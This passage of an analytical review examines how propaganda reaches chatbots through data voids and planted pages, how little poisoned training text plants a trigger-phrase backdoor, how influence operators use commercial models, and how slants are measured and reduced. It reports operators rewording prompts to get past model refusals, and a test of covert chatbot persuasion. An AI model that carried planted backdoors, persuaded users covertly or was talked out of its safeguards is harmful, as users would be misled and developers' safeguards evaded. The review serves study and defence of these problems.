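Alyukov and colleagues argue that their results don't fit LLM grooming. If flooding the web had worked, chatbots would have cited the Pravda network in answers to many kinds of questions. Instead, the links clustered around narrow claims that no reliable outlet had covered, which suggests that chatbots cited the network because better sources were missing. To get such a link, a user would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject, and the chatbot's safeguards would have to fail. Alyukov and colleagues also warn that exaggerating the threat can reduce trust in accurate news and increase support for repressive policies.

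NewsGuard's staff also blame data voids. Its co-chief executive, Crovitz, titled a commentary *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. Sadeghi reports that chatbots handle heavily covered events such as the Bucha massacre well but have problems where there is little credible reporting. The two sides largely agree about where chatbots fail, but not about how often this happens or whether Russia is responsible.

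The clustering of links rules out broad success for grooming, but narrow success remains possible, because a campaign that works only where it has no competition would produce the same pattern. Some data voids also exist because the story is false, and in those cases "data void" and "manipulation" describe the same event. Sadeghi gives the example of Jepp Hansen, a Danish pilot who, according to Russian state media, died in a missile strike while training Ukrainian forces. Denmark's military denied the story and said it had no such instructor. No newspaper had reported the death because Hansen did not exist, so anyone who searched for him found mainly material from the people who had invented him. Several chatbots repeated the claim.

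Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people may create voids deliberately. The Cipher Brief responds that their audit came fourteen months before the Project 2026 leak, and that the 5% of failures occurred in exactly the voids Russia is trying to fill. The leak is further evidence that Russian operators intend to influence chatbots, but not that they succeed.

Guerra and colleagues provide that kind of evidence, though not for a real campaign. They invented harmless claims, for example that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red, and checked that there was little or nothing online about each claim. They then published one page about each and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro short questions in neutral, excited and skeptical tones.

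The planted material appeared in 31% of answers, almost always with a link to the page. The rate was 42% for the 41 pages that search engines could find most easily. These percentages imply that the 15 least visible pages never appeared. Only 27% of the answers that cited or used the material carried a warning. Skeptical questions reduced the success rate slightly, and the study found no large differences between the chatbots.

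These rates apply only to users who already know the claim and ask about it. Someone who has never heard of red aircraft in Singapore won't encounter the page. A planted page therefore works best as the second step of an operation, when people who have seen a rumor on social media ask a chatbot whether it is true. The claims were also harmless, so they called for less caution than an accusation against a government would. Nobody was publishing corrections either. In the one test that tied a claim to a heavily covered news story, the planted material appeared in only one of nine answers.

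Even if one page can fill a void, the Pravda network's millions of articles could help in two ways. They cover many obscure subjects, so some will match whatever people later ask about. They also make one source look like several. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2026) cites research in which repetition led models to prefer a claim from an unreliable source to one from a credible source. Miller found that answers in the Demos audit cited the Foundation to Battle Injustice's material through 437 different links, across sites that reinforced one another.

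Copies also make the network harder to block. Sadeghi reports that in May 2025 some chatbots no longer cited Pravda sites but still repeated the same stories from other Russian propaganda outlets. Maristany de las Casas found only two links to the Pravda network in 300 answers, although 18% of the answers cited a Russian state-attributed source. An audit that counts only Pravda links will therefore miss much of the problem, and a drop in those links doesn't show that fewer users receive the claims.

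Reliable reporting seems to help models reject false narratives, as the data-void explanation predicts. Abu-Fadel reports that Morgan Wack and other researchers found that models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of the rest. Fact-checking may not explain the whole gap, because fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims, which journalists are also more likely to cover.

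### What language adds

Language made little difference in the audit by Maristany de las Casas. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in French and German. The data-void explanation would predict this, because all four languages have large news industries that cover the war.

Smaller languages are a better test of this. Sadeghi reports that tests by *The Times* of London and the Nordic Observatory for Digital Media and Information Disorder found chatbots particularly prone to citing Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. She attributes this to the small amount of reliable text in these languages. This is plausible, but she gives no rates, so it is unclear how much worse the chatbots did in these languages than in English. The finding is also only about citations, and in the audit by Alyukov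 and colleagues, most answers that cited the network did not use it to support a falsehood.

Chatbots search across languages, so they can fill a void in one language with sources from another. Those sources can be propaganda or corrections. Microsoft's Copilot answered the Mandarin question about the Taiwanese petition by citing an English article from a network of fake news sites, according to NewsGuard. In the audit by Maristany de las Casas, ChatGPT answered Italian, Spanish and German questions about war crimes by citing the same English article, which an Azerbaijani site had copied from RT. But the digital literacy researcher Mike Caulfield told NPR that when only a Turkish source had debunked a conspiracy theory, a chatbot found the source and summarized it for him.

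When sources in different languages contradict each other, a chatbot has to choose between them or report the conflict. Östling and Kurfalı tested this with 12 models by inserting two incompatible statements into a collection of up to 34 news articles. For example, an English article might name John Delcroft as the original singer of an invented band, while a Chinese article named John Ashwren. The researchers asked each model who the singer was, then swapped the languages of the two statements and asked again. A model that gave the English article's answer both times was choosing by language rather than by name.

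Nearly all answers gave only one of the two names. In the collections of about 25,000 words, GPT-5.2 mentioned both names in only 13 of 2,400 answers. The question asked for only a full name, which discouraged longer replies, but in a smaller test without that instruction, most answers still didn't mention the conflict. Users who saw only one name would not learn from the answer that a planted page contradicts a reliable one.

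How often language decided the choice depended on the model and the two languages. In the longest collections, language mattered most when GPT-5-mini chose between English and Russian. It decided 97 of those 120 comparisons (81%), and GPT-5-mini followed the English statement in 93 of the 97. Östling and Kurfalı conclude that language decides at most about 10% of cases, but they compare the 97 with 1,200, the number of comparisons for all ten language pairs together. The models as a group disfavored Russian against each of the other four languages, and in the longest collections they tended to favor Chinese. Poor Russian skills can't easily explain the bias against Russian, because the models found the answer when all the articles were in Russian.

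Many models also favored the language of the question. When GPT-5-nano chose the Russian statement, it was nearly always because the question was in Russian. A false Russian-language article would therefore have little advantage when someone asks in English, but more when someone asks in Russian. This may help explain why a propaganda network would publish in many languages, not only Russian.

Real searches differ from this test in ways that could change the result. Most of the models were small, and the reasoning models ran at their lowest reasoning setting. The statements were about invented people in ordinary news articles, so nothing marked either source as unreliable. A chatbot that considers a website's reputation might reject a Danish Pravda article even when the question is in Danish. An audit that put the same false claims to the same chatbots in Danish and English would show whether,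 despite such safeguards, they repeat the claims more often in Danish, where sources are scarcer.

### Text planted in training data

A small amount of text can be enough to plant one specific behavior. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included poisoned documents, which made the models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

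A political slant is probably harder to plant than a response to a trigger phrase. The trigger phrase appeared almost nowhere else in the training text, but an opinion about NATO has to compete with everything else people have written about NATO, so the number of planted documents would probably have to grow with the amount of ordinary text. Developers also train and test their models on political questions, whereas they are unlikely to type an attacker's secret phrase by accident. Finally, a slant has to show up in answers to many differently worded questions, while a single cue was enough to produce the planted gibberish.

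Waight and colleagues shifted a model's political answers, but they used thousands of articles under the favorable conditions described earlier. The Pravda network publishes 3.6 million articles a year, but that number is not a direct measure of its influence on training. The articles are spread over many languages, and most are copies of existing stories, which developers often remove as duplicates.

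A false claim about an obscure person or place falls between these two cases. A name like Jepp Hansen, much like a trigger phrase, appears in little other training text, so a modest number of articles might be enough to teach a model the false story. In an exploratory part of their analysis, Wack and his colleagues found signs that fact-checks may improve a model's later answers once they enter its training data. If a few corrections can change what a model has learned about a narrow claim, a few falsehoods might do so too.

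## How do influence operations use models to reach foreign audiences, and does it work?

Influence operations use models mainly to write, translate and rewrite text for people whose language the operators know poorly. Few real people read most of this text. The operations that reached larger audiences did so through radio stations, popular accounts and news sites. No published case shows an operator exploiting cross-lingual or cultural bias. In experiments, chatbots that openly argue a case can change opinions substantially, but one that argued covertly for eight weeks had little effect.

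### A shortage of people who know the audience

In January 2023, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* predicted with high confidence that language models would be useful to propagandists. It also predicted that cheap text would attract more of them, favour firms that produce propaganda for hire, and help writers who know little of their target's language or culture. It listed other things an operation needs, including a way to distribute the text and an audience that will believe it, neither of which a model supplies by writing well.

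Later that year, *The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media* (Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, 2023), a RAND Corporation paper, described this shortage in the Chinese military, whose researchers routinely complained that they had too few staff with foreign-language skills and cross-cultural understanding. Free tools could already translate the words, but learning how Americans talk and what they care about was harder, because China's censorship of foreign websites also restricts its own propagandists. Even in Taiwan, where most people speak Mandarin, Chinese operations gave themselves away by writing in the mainland's simplified characters.

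Marcellino and colleagues expected language models to close this gap, but in 2023 they had no evidence that Beijing was using them to write social media posts. They also asked whether the Chinese Communist Party would tolerate unorthodox messages, even covert ones aimed at foreigners, since its foreign propaganda tends to repeat domestic talking points.

Evidence of Chinese use has since appeared, though the cases point to police, contractors and unidentified operators rather than the military. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that prompted ChatGPT in simplified Chinese. One group probably worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients. It posed as ordinary Americans and used a regional newspaper's reporting on power prices to complain that data centers were raising their electricity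 bills. This local grievance was far from the party's usual slogans. The other group asked for comments in English, Italian, Japanese and, for Taiwanese readers, traditional Chinese. A model can therefore correct the mistake of using simplified characters there without extra work. This group's content was more conventional, since one user told ChatGPT to write whatever would benefit China.

### What operators ask models to do

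The usual pattern is to prompt in one language and publish in another. OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes accounts, probably from China, that produced English comments and long Spanish articles. Latin American news sites published the articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign to defend Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader whom police had arrested in Argentina. Its operators, some of whom probably worked from Armenia, Uruguay and Pakistan, translated articles from Russian into Argentinian Spanish. Other accounts then generated comments about those articles. The user in Pakistan was working for hire, and nothing in the case suggests that a government was involved.

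Commercial firms have become important customers, as the 2023 forecast expected. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine operations, two of which the company traced to businesses:

- LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It sometimes rewrote one story in opposite political directions for different countries.
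- BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to build a system for managing about a thousand fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters. Its fake news site also republished articles from Chinese and Russian state-aligned outlets without naming them.

LKM's targets included the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and its politics changed from country to country. Anthropic suspects that a customer had an interest in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda, but it could not identify any customer.

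Influence operations often publish under invented authors. A Russian-linked ChatGPT user wrote commentary that appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline and no credible evidence that he exists. An Iranian operation that OpenAI disrupted in October 2026 placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven fake Western journalists, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

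Office work makes up a surprising share of the documented use, though the 2023 forecast gave it less attention than propaganda itself. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, then score the staff's articles to help decide whom to fire. Three Iranian state-aligned institutions used Claude for manuals, project plans and lists of targets. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement had it polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". Such work helps an operation run more people and accounts, but does not involve a foreign audience.

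Google published similar findings in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025). Operators used its Gemini models to develop personas and messages, translate text and adapt it to particular audiences. Iranian operators accounted for about three quarters of this use. That share may reflect who had access to Gemini more than who runs the most propaganda.

These counts don't measure how common each practice is. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, and each company sees only its own customers. The Chinese police reports also mentioned locally run copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, which leave no record with an American company.

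### Does the text pass as local?

Some of the strangest text in these operations was written without ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerns the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community that claimed to be based in Israel. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute and told the model to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. They did not use ChatGPT for the institute's website, where an article on Germany mentioned "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the usual nickname for a German coalition of socialists, liberals and greens, and an older kind of machine translation had probably left the word untranslated. A related Telegram channel, supposedly American, promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy", though OpenAI does not say who wrote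 that.

The operators of a Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, made a similar mistake. Their first hashtag, meaning "right-wing symbiont", was unidiomatic Japanese, and they seem to have replaced it with a more natural version a few weeks later. ChatGPT had refused to help plan the campaign and apparently wrote none of its posts. Whether another model wrote the first hashtag is unknown.

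These contrasts modestly support the forecast that models would help operators who lack language skills. But they come from two cases, and investigators are more likely to notice a glaring error than a competent sentence. None of the company reports includes a comparison by native speakers of posts written with and without a model. News sites in Africa and Latin America accepted some articles, which suggests that the language was good enough, unless the operators paid for placement. In the Rudnev case, OpenAI could not confirm how the articles had been submitted or accepted.

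Operators now also worry that their text will sound machine-written. Several asked ChatGPT to avoid em-dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI. On a Ghanaian site, someone removed the dashes from a finished article and garbled the text.

The 2023 report's prediction that propaganda would become harder to discover has proved only partly right. Investigators used to find networks by searching for identical posts, and a model can now reword each one. But the developer of a commercial model can see the operators' requests, sometimes before anything is published. Starting from a set of AI-generated posts, OpenAI used such requests to uncover the Burke Institute. Investigators could also identify LKM's sites without seeing any prompts, because on one day in September 2025 the sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another.

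### Who reads it?

Companies usually rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six. In Category One, the material stayed in one community on one platform. In Category Three, it reached several communities on several platforms, and in Category Four, it reached mainstream media. The table covers the operations with the clearest information about their reach.

| Operation | Output languages | Observed reach | Category | Source |
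|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on technology and tariffs, from China | English, Chinese, Italian, Japanese | Little or no engagement | 1 | OpenAI |
| LKM's fake news sites, from France | About 20 | Almost none outside its own network | 2 | Anthropic |
| BBS Bilisim's fake accounts, from Turkey | Not specified | No sign of reaching real communities | 2 | Anthropic |
| Three state-aligned institutions in Iran | Farsi, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish, English | Channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards | 3 | Anthropic |
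| International Burke Institute, from Russia | Mostly English, some German | Few views; related Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | 3 | OpenAI |
| Rybar, a pro-Kremlin network | Russian, English, Spanish | One post with over 150,000 views | 3 | OpenAI |
| Defence of Konstantin Rudnev, from several countries | Argentinian Spanish | Some articles on regional news sites | 4 | OpenAI |
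| Radio station in the Central African Republic, run by a Russian speaker | Not specified | Daily broadcasts | 4 | Anthropic |

The categories describe where material travelled, not how many people saw it. The Rudnev campaign reached Category Four because a few news sites carried its articles, although its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. Rybar reached only Category Three, yet its main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers.

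Rybar also provides the closest thing to an experiment. One of its users generated seven posts with a single prompt, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most popular got over 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. The batch shows that audience size can vary widely for similar text, but not whether a human would have done better, because a model wrote all six posts.

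Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, had made the same point two years earlier, telling NPR in a report carried by Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps operators produce more and translate better but doesn't solve their main problem, which is reaching people in a credible way. Anthropic likewise found the widest real audiences where state media distributed the material by radio, satellite and television. Sputnik, for example, already had an audience before Claude could be used to write its articles faster.

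Operators may also overstate their success. In its own software, BBS Bilisim claimed millions of views for one Malaysian official's account, a figure Anthropic could not verify. The Chinese police reports described an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. But the videos OpenAI could trace to the campaign against Takaichi had at most four views each, and the user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

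The largest recorded success relied heavily on people. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a Russian campaign in Latin America that it called "Dark Clark". OpenAI placed the campaign in Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators got local knowledge by running a research centre with local employees, who apparently had no idea that they worked for Russians. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the centre published was those employees' own research. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior, but also to create fake leaked documents.

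*Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence of what a model adds. It compares the output of one website, DCWeekly, before and after the site began using OpenAI's models in September 2023 to rewrite articles from elsewhere. DCWeekly had ties to Russia and posed as an American news outlet. With the models, it published more and covered a wider range of subjects. When the researchers showed Americans articles from both periods, the later ones were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

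This fits the company reports, where the evidence that models make propaganda cheaper is much clearer than the evidence that they make it effective. But the finding comes from one site that wrote in English, the language in which models perform best. Other things may have changed at the site in the same month, and survey participants were paid to read articles that they might never have opened on their own. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) also concludes that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains in question.

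### Has any operation exploited a model's bias?

No case in these reports shows an operator exploiting cross-lingual or cultural bias. Exploiting cross-lingual bias would mean choosing a prompt language because it made the model more favourable to one side or less likely to refuse. The documented operators told the model what to write, so they had little need to look for a language in which it already had the slant they wanted. The operator in the Central African Republic supplied pro-Russian and anti-French talking points. When Claude marked some claims as unverified, an operator tied to Russian state media told it to drop the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

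Some operators responded to refusals by changing the wording. When Claude identified a document as material for political defamation, BBS Bilisim's operators negotiated milder language. When it objected to scoring employees on their politics, the operator in the Central African Republic relabelled the criteria in neutral terms. Neither is reported to have tried another language. The user who wanted to attack Takaichi went ahead without ChatGPT.

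Some operators may have benefited from bias by accident. Many wrote their instructions in Russian or Chinese, and models' answers are somewhat more favourable to Russia and China in those languages, as Chupilkin and Lim and Röttger found. But the operators often wanted the result in English, and those studies did not test whether a Russian instruction changes the slant of an English post. OpenAI and Anthropic could test this by translating the operators' prompts and comparing the results, but outsiders can't, because the companies have published only descriptions of the prompts and a few examples.

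The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried to exploit a model's slant in a particular language. A Russian speaker who prompts in Russian to get slanted answers looks the same in a company's records as one who does so out of habit. An operation that relied on the slanted answers of ordinary chatbots would not need an account. Planting text for chatbots to repeat doesn't need one either, and the leaked Russian plans show that at least one contractor intends to do this. But that tactic tries to create a slant rather than use an existing one.

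Cultural bias probably helps some operators and hinders others. A model that leans toward American assumptions suits a Chinese operator posing as an American parent worried about electricity bills. It hinders a Russian writing for listeners in Bangui or an Iranian writing for Malaysians, because those audiences' values differ more from the model's defaults. The bias also worries some likely users. An article in the Chinese military's newspaper, which Marcellino and colleagues cite, warned that ChatGPT's answers carry an implicit bias toward Western political values and could influence its Chinese users.

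Operators can reduce the handicap by giving the model local material. The operator in Bangui fed Claude posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels so that it would copy their style. BBS Bilisim loaded census data and millions of voter records to find divisions over race, religion and royalty in each of Malaysia's 222 constituencies. The man in Bangladesh who produced fake news in Bengali asked for stories simple enough for "even village people", but he was writing for his own country. The reports don't measure how often a model misjudges the audience when an operator lacks such help.

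### What AI persuasion can do

The best experiments on AI persuasion involve conversations, which few influence operations have attempted. Hause Lin and colleagues ran these experiments before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, randomly assigning people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025).

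In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved about 10 points toward that candidate. Americans may have been harder to persuade because they already knew a lot about both candidates, though the comparison between countries was not randomized. All these effects were larger than the usual effects of television advertisements.

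The models persuaded people mainly by presenting facts and evidence, and were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using either. Some of their claims were false, and in all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. If people are persuaded mainly by factual claims, a model that gets more facts wrong in one language could mislead people who use it in that language, even without rhetorical skill.

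In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donation result is particularly useful because people gave real money, whereas a voter who reports a change of mind may not act on it.

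Both studies paired a persuader with someone willing to talk, but the operations in the table mostly failed to find such people. The case closest to the studies is an operation that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement. Its operators cloned a real activist's account and held live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. That gave them trust and attention, but nobody outside the operation knows whether it changed anyone's mind.

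Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested covert persuasion in *Eight Weeks of Stealth AI Persuasion Has Little Effect on Political Views* (November 2026). Some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, these participants' opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot.

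Differences in exposure probably explain much of the gap. An openly persuasive chatbot spends the whole conversation on one subject, while a covert one has to wait for the user to raise it and then say little enough to escape notice. The result is evidence against the idea that a hidden slant steadily shifts people's views, but covert persuasion might still work with a different policy, a bolder chatbot or a subject on which people had no opinion.

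### A slight slant and very many users

Most influence operations fail because they don't reach enough people. A popular chatbot's slanted answers don't have this problem, because users come to it with questions. The same slant can also push everyone who asks in that language in the same direction, so even a tiny average effect could add up. If 100 million people used a model in one language and its slant changed the vote of one in a thousand, 100,000 votes would change, which could decide a very close election but not most elections.

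The 1-point shift in the stealth experiment can't be multiplied by the number of users to estimate how many people change sides. A shift of 1 point on an opinion scale doesn't mean that one person in a hundred changes sides, since most people could move slightly and still vote as before. Nobody knows whether the true share is one in a thousand, one in a million or zero.

The slants described in earlier sections also differ from that experiment in ways that point in both directions:

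- The experimental chatbot was built to argue. A model that describes China's government more warmly in Chinese is usually just answering a question, so each exposure is weaker.
- People may raise the subject rarely, as Waight and colleagues found for Chinese politics.
- The chatbot in the experiment opposed its users' views. A slant that comes from a country's own media will often agree with what people there already believe, and may make them more certain instead of converting them.
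- Eight weeks is short. Some people will use chatbots for decades, and a child who learns about a war from one has no earlier opinion to defend.

An experiment large enough to measure such a small effect would be hard to run. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups, researchers need roughly this many people:

People per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

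On a 100-point scale where opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting an effect of 1 point requires about 10,000 people per group. Detecting an effect of a tenth of a point requires about a million. Asking people's opinions beforehand reduces these numbers, because researchers can then compare each person's later answer with their earlier one. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the required group sizes fall to about 3,600 and 360,000. The larger figure is still more than 200 times the size of each group in the stealth experiment if its participants had been split into two equal groups.

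Researchers would also need two versions of a chatbot that differ only in their slant, and would have to randomly assign people to them for months or years. Only a developer could do this with a commercial chatbot at full scale, and it would have to deliberately give some customers a version it believed to be biased. Comparing people who already use a model in Chinese with people who use it in English is easier, but researchers would learn little from it because the two groups also read different newspapers, live under different governments and had different opinions before they used the chatbot.

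## What reduces these differences, and at what cost?

Several techniques make a model's answers more alike across languages, but there is little evidence that they make the answers more accurate. Consistency training and steering have reduced measured differences in small open models, though steering can leave a model unable to give a usable answer to half the questions in some languages. Filters and blocklists remove known propaganda sites but miss much of the same text elsewhere, and they require someone to decide what to remove.

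### Cleaning and widening the training data

Before pretraining, a developer can run a provenance check, which compares the web addresses in the training data with a list of outlets and their owners. Li and colleagues have built such a list, with 1,183 addresses for state and public media in 173 countries and seven levels of state control. A developer could use it to count, remove or give less weight to an outlet's pages. But this check would miss copies on other sites, where Waight and colleagues found most of the Chinese state wording. Finding those copies requires comparing the text itself, as Waight and colleagues did.

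Removing duplicates requires no judgment about which outlets are propaganda. Li and colleagues found 118 million state-media articles in two open training sets whose makers had removed copies only within each batch of crawled pages. Removing copies across all batches would leave 58 million, but it wouldn't catch pages that copy only some passages. Waight and colleagues found state wording in CulturaX even though its makers had already removed duplicates.

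In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe a more aggressive approach, which they used to build a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages at the Latvian company Tilde. For most languages, their filter marks a paragraph as a duplicate if over half of its five-word sequences have appeared before, and a whole page if over half of its paragraphs are duplicates. They also excluded websites on blacklists of propaganda sources, citing the work of Latvia's media regulator.

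Bergmanis and colleagues considered some of the remaining Russian text anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so they used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. A topic filter doesn't distinguish between a Kremlin columnist and an exiled journalist writing about the same battle, so it probably also removed some of the best Russian reporting on the war. They tested the model on five benchmarks covering grammar, reading, knowledge and reasoning, which don't show whether the filter improved its political answers.

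To improve its model in neglected languages, the same project repeated text in smaller languages up to about 2.5 times, which raised Latvian from 9.8 billion tokens to 22.9 billion, and gave all languages equal weight at the start and end of training. In the smaller languages, the model made as few as a tenth of the language errors that Google's Gemma 2 made. But it scored 59.9% on a translated test of general knowledge, about 9 points below the best of the three models it was compared with. Repeating text can improve a model's grammar without adding facts, and it also repeats any propaganda in the text. State-controlled outlets supply about a tenth of the text in Uyghur, and that share would not change if every page appeared twice.

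Training data in Uyghur needs to include more independent text, which is hard to get. Waight and colleagues point out that state-owned outlets often have no paywall, while some major independent publishers are suing AI companies for using their work without payment. A developer that wants a better balance may have to pay for independent text.

### Post-training for consistent answers

The effect of slanted training text is difficult to undo. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers can't easily remove particular influences without damaging the model's quality. Post-training can still change which answers the model tends to give.

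One approach is to collect *preference data*, pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, in many languages. The cheapest way is to translate English pairs. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) used a GPT-5 model to translate 3,000 examples into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. Each translated pair keeps the English rating of which answer is better. Training on the Swahili pairs may make a model more helpful in Swahili, but it doesn't teach the model what Swahili speakers would have preferred. That would require new ratings from Swahili speakers, which cost much more.

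Another approach trains the model to give consistent answers across languages. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies* gives the example of a user who has told the model that he is British. When he asks about literature, the model names Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish. To correct this, the researchers had each model answer multiple-choice questions about everyday life in eight languages. If one answer was more common than any other and appeared in at least two languages, they made it the preferred answer in all eight. They then trained the model on these preferences with direct preference optimization, the technique Weeber and colleagues used to shift models' politics.

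They measured agreement with a version of Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance:

Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 0 when a model's answers in different languages match no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always match. Training raised it from 0.31 to 0.41 for a small Qwen 2.5 model, from 0.41 to 0.48 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.58 to 0.66 for Gemma 2. The models also became more consistent when they answered in their own words. The training reportedly preserved most of the models' cultural knowledge and attention to who the user is. A variant with a less strict consensus recovered most of what was lost.

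These gains are moderate, and the answer a model gives in most languages may not be a good one to train it towards. If it gives an American answer in five languages and local answers in three, the training makes all eight American. On factual questions, the same training could correct a falsehood that the model repeats only in Russian, or spread one that it repeats in most languages. The study didn't test this because it chose questions with no single correct answer.

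*Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that, instead of using a vote, penalizes a model when translating a question changes how likely it is to give each answer. A second penalty keeps the model close to its original version, so that it can't become consistent by giving the same empty reply to everything. The method improved consistency across 26 languages and can target a single weak language. Like the vote, it rewards agreement whether or not the shared answer is right.

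### Steering a model while it writes

*Activation steering* leaves a model's weights alone and changes the numbers passing through its layers as it writes. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, tested it on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, in four steps:

1. They ran 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts in English through the model and recorded the output of its 1,024 *attention heads*, the parts that determine how much each word draws on earlier ones.
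2. For each head, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart. The best was right 90% of the time. They kept the 256 heads whose classifiers did best.
3. In each of these heads, they averaged the outputs for each kind of text and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction that points from conservative to liberal, or the reverse.
4. As the model answered questions, they added a multiple of that direction to the head's output.

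New output = old output + α × σ × direction

Here α is the strength of the push, and σ adjusts for how much each head's output normally varies along that direction.

The model then took the Political Compass test. In English, its answers moved the intended way with all 11 wordings of the instructions. The directions came from English text but also moved its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. The paper shows the size of these shifts only in charts but gives exact figures for the damage. The table shows the average number of the 62 statements that got a refusal or an irrelevant reply at a strength of 25.

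| Language | Before steering | Steered toward conservative | Steered toward liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

The liberal push ruined more than half of the Turkish answers but did almost no harm to the English ones, so a developer that checked only English would have missed the problem. The model's new political position in Turkish is therefore based on fewer than 30 statements. At a strength of 30, pushing in either direction also ruined more than half of the Romanian answers.

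Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, designed a version meant to work evenly across languages, and tested it on 7-billion-parameter models from Mistral and DeepSeek. They first rotate each language's internal numbers to line up with the English ones. They then calculate one average direction between politically biased and neutral states, and vary the strength of the push from word to word:

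Strength = maximum strength × (1 − uncertainty)

Uncertainty is 0 when the model gives one next word all the probability and 1 when every word is equally likely, so the method pushes hardest when uncertainty is lowest. The formula printed in the paper would push answers away from neutral, but the text makes clear that the aim is to push them toward it.

The researchers scored answers to the 62 Political Compass statements in 32 languages on a scale from −10 (left or libertarian) to +10 (right or authoritarian). Steering moved the average score from 2.62 to 0.90 in Zulu, from −2.49 to −0.78 in Portuguese and from −1.10 to −0.37 in English. The gap between the two most distant languages fell from 5.1 points to 1.7.

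However, the scores in all 32 languages shrank by similar proportions, mostly to about a third. Milder wording could produce this without any change of opinion, because the scoring counts "strongly agree" as twice as much as "agree" and also depends on a classifier's confidence in interpreting the answer. The researchers report that quality hardly suffered, but their quality scores are for two older steering methods and measure length, coherence and vocabulary, not truth. They acknowledge that using English as the reference may leave an English slant in every language.

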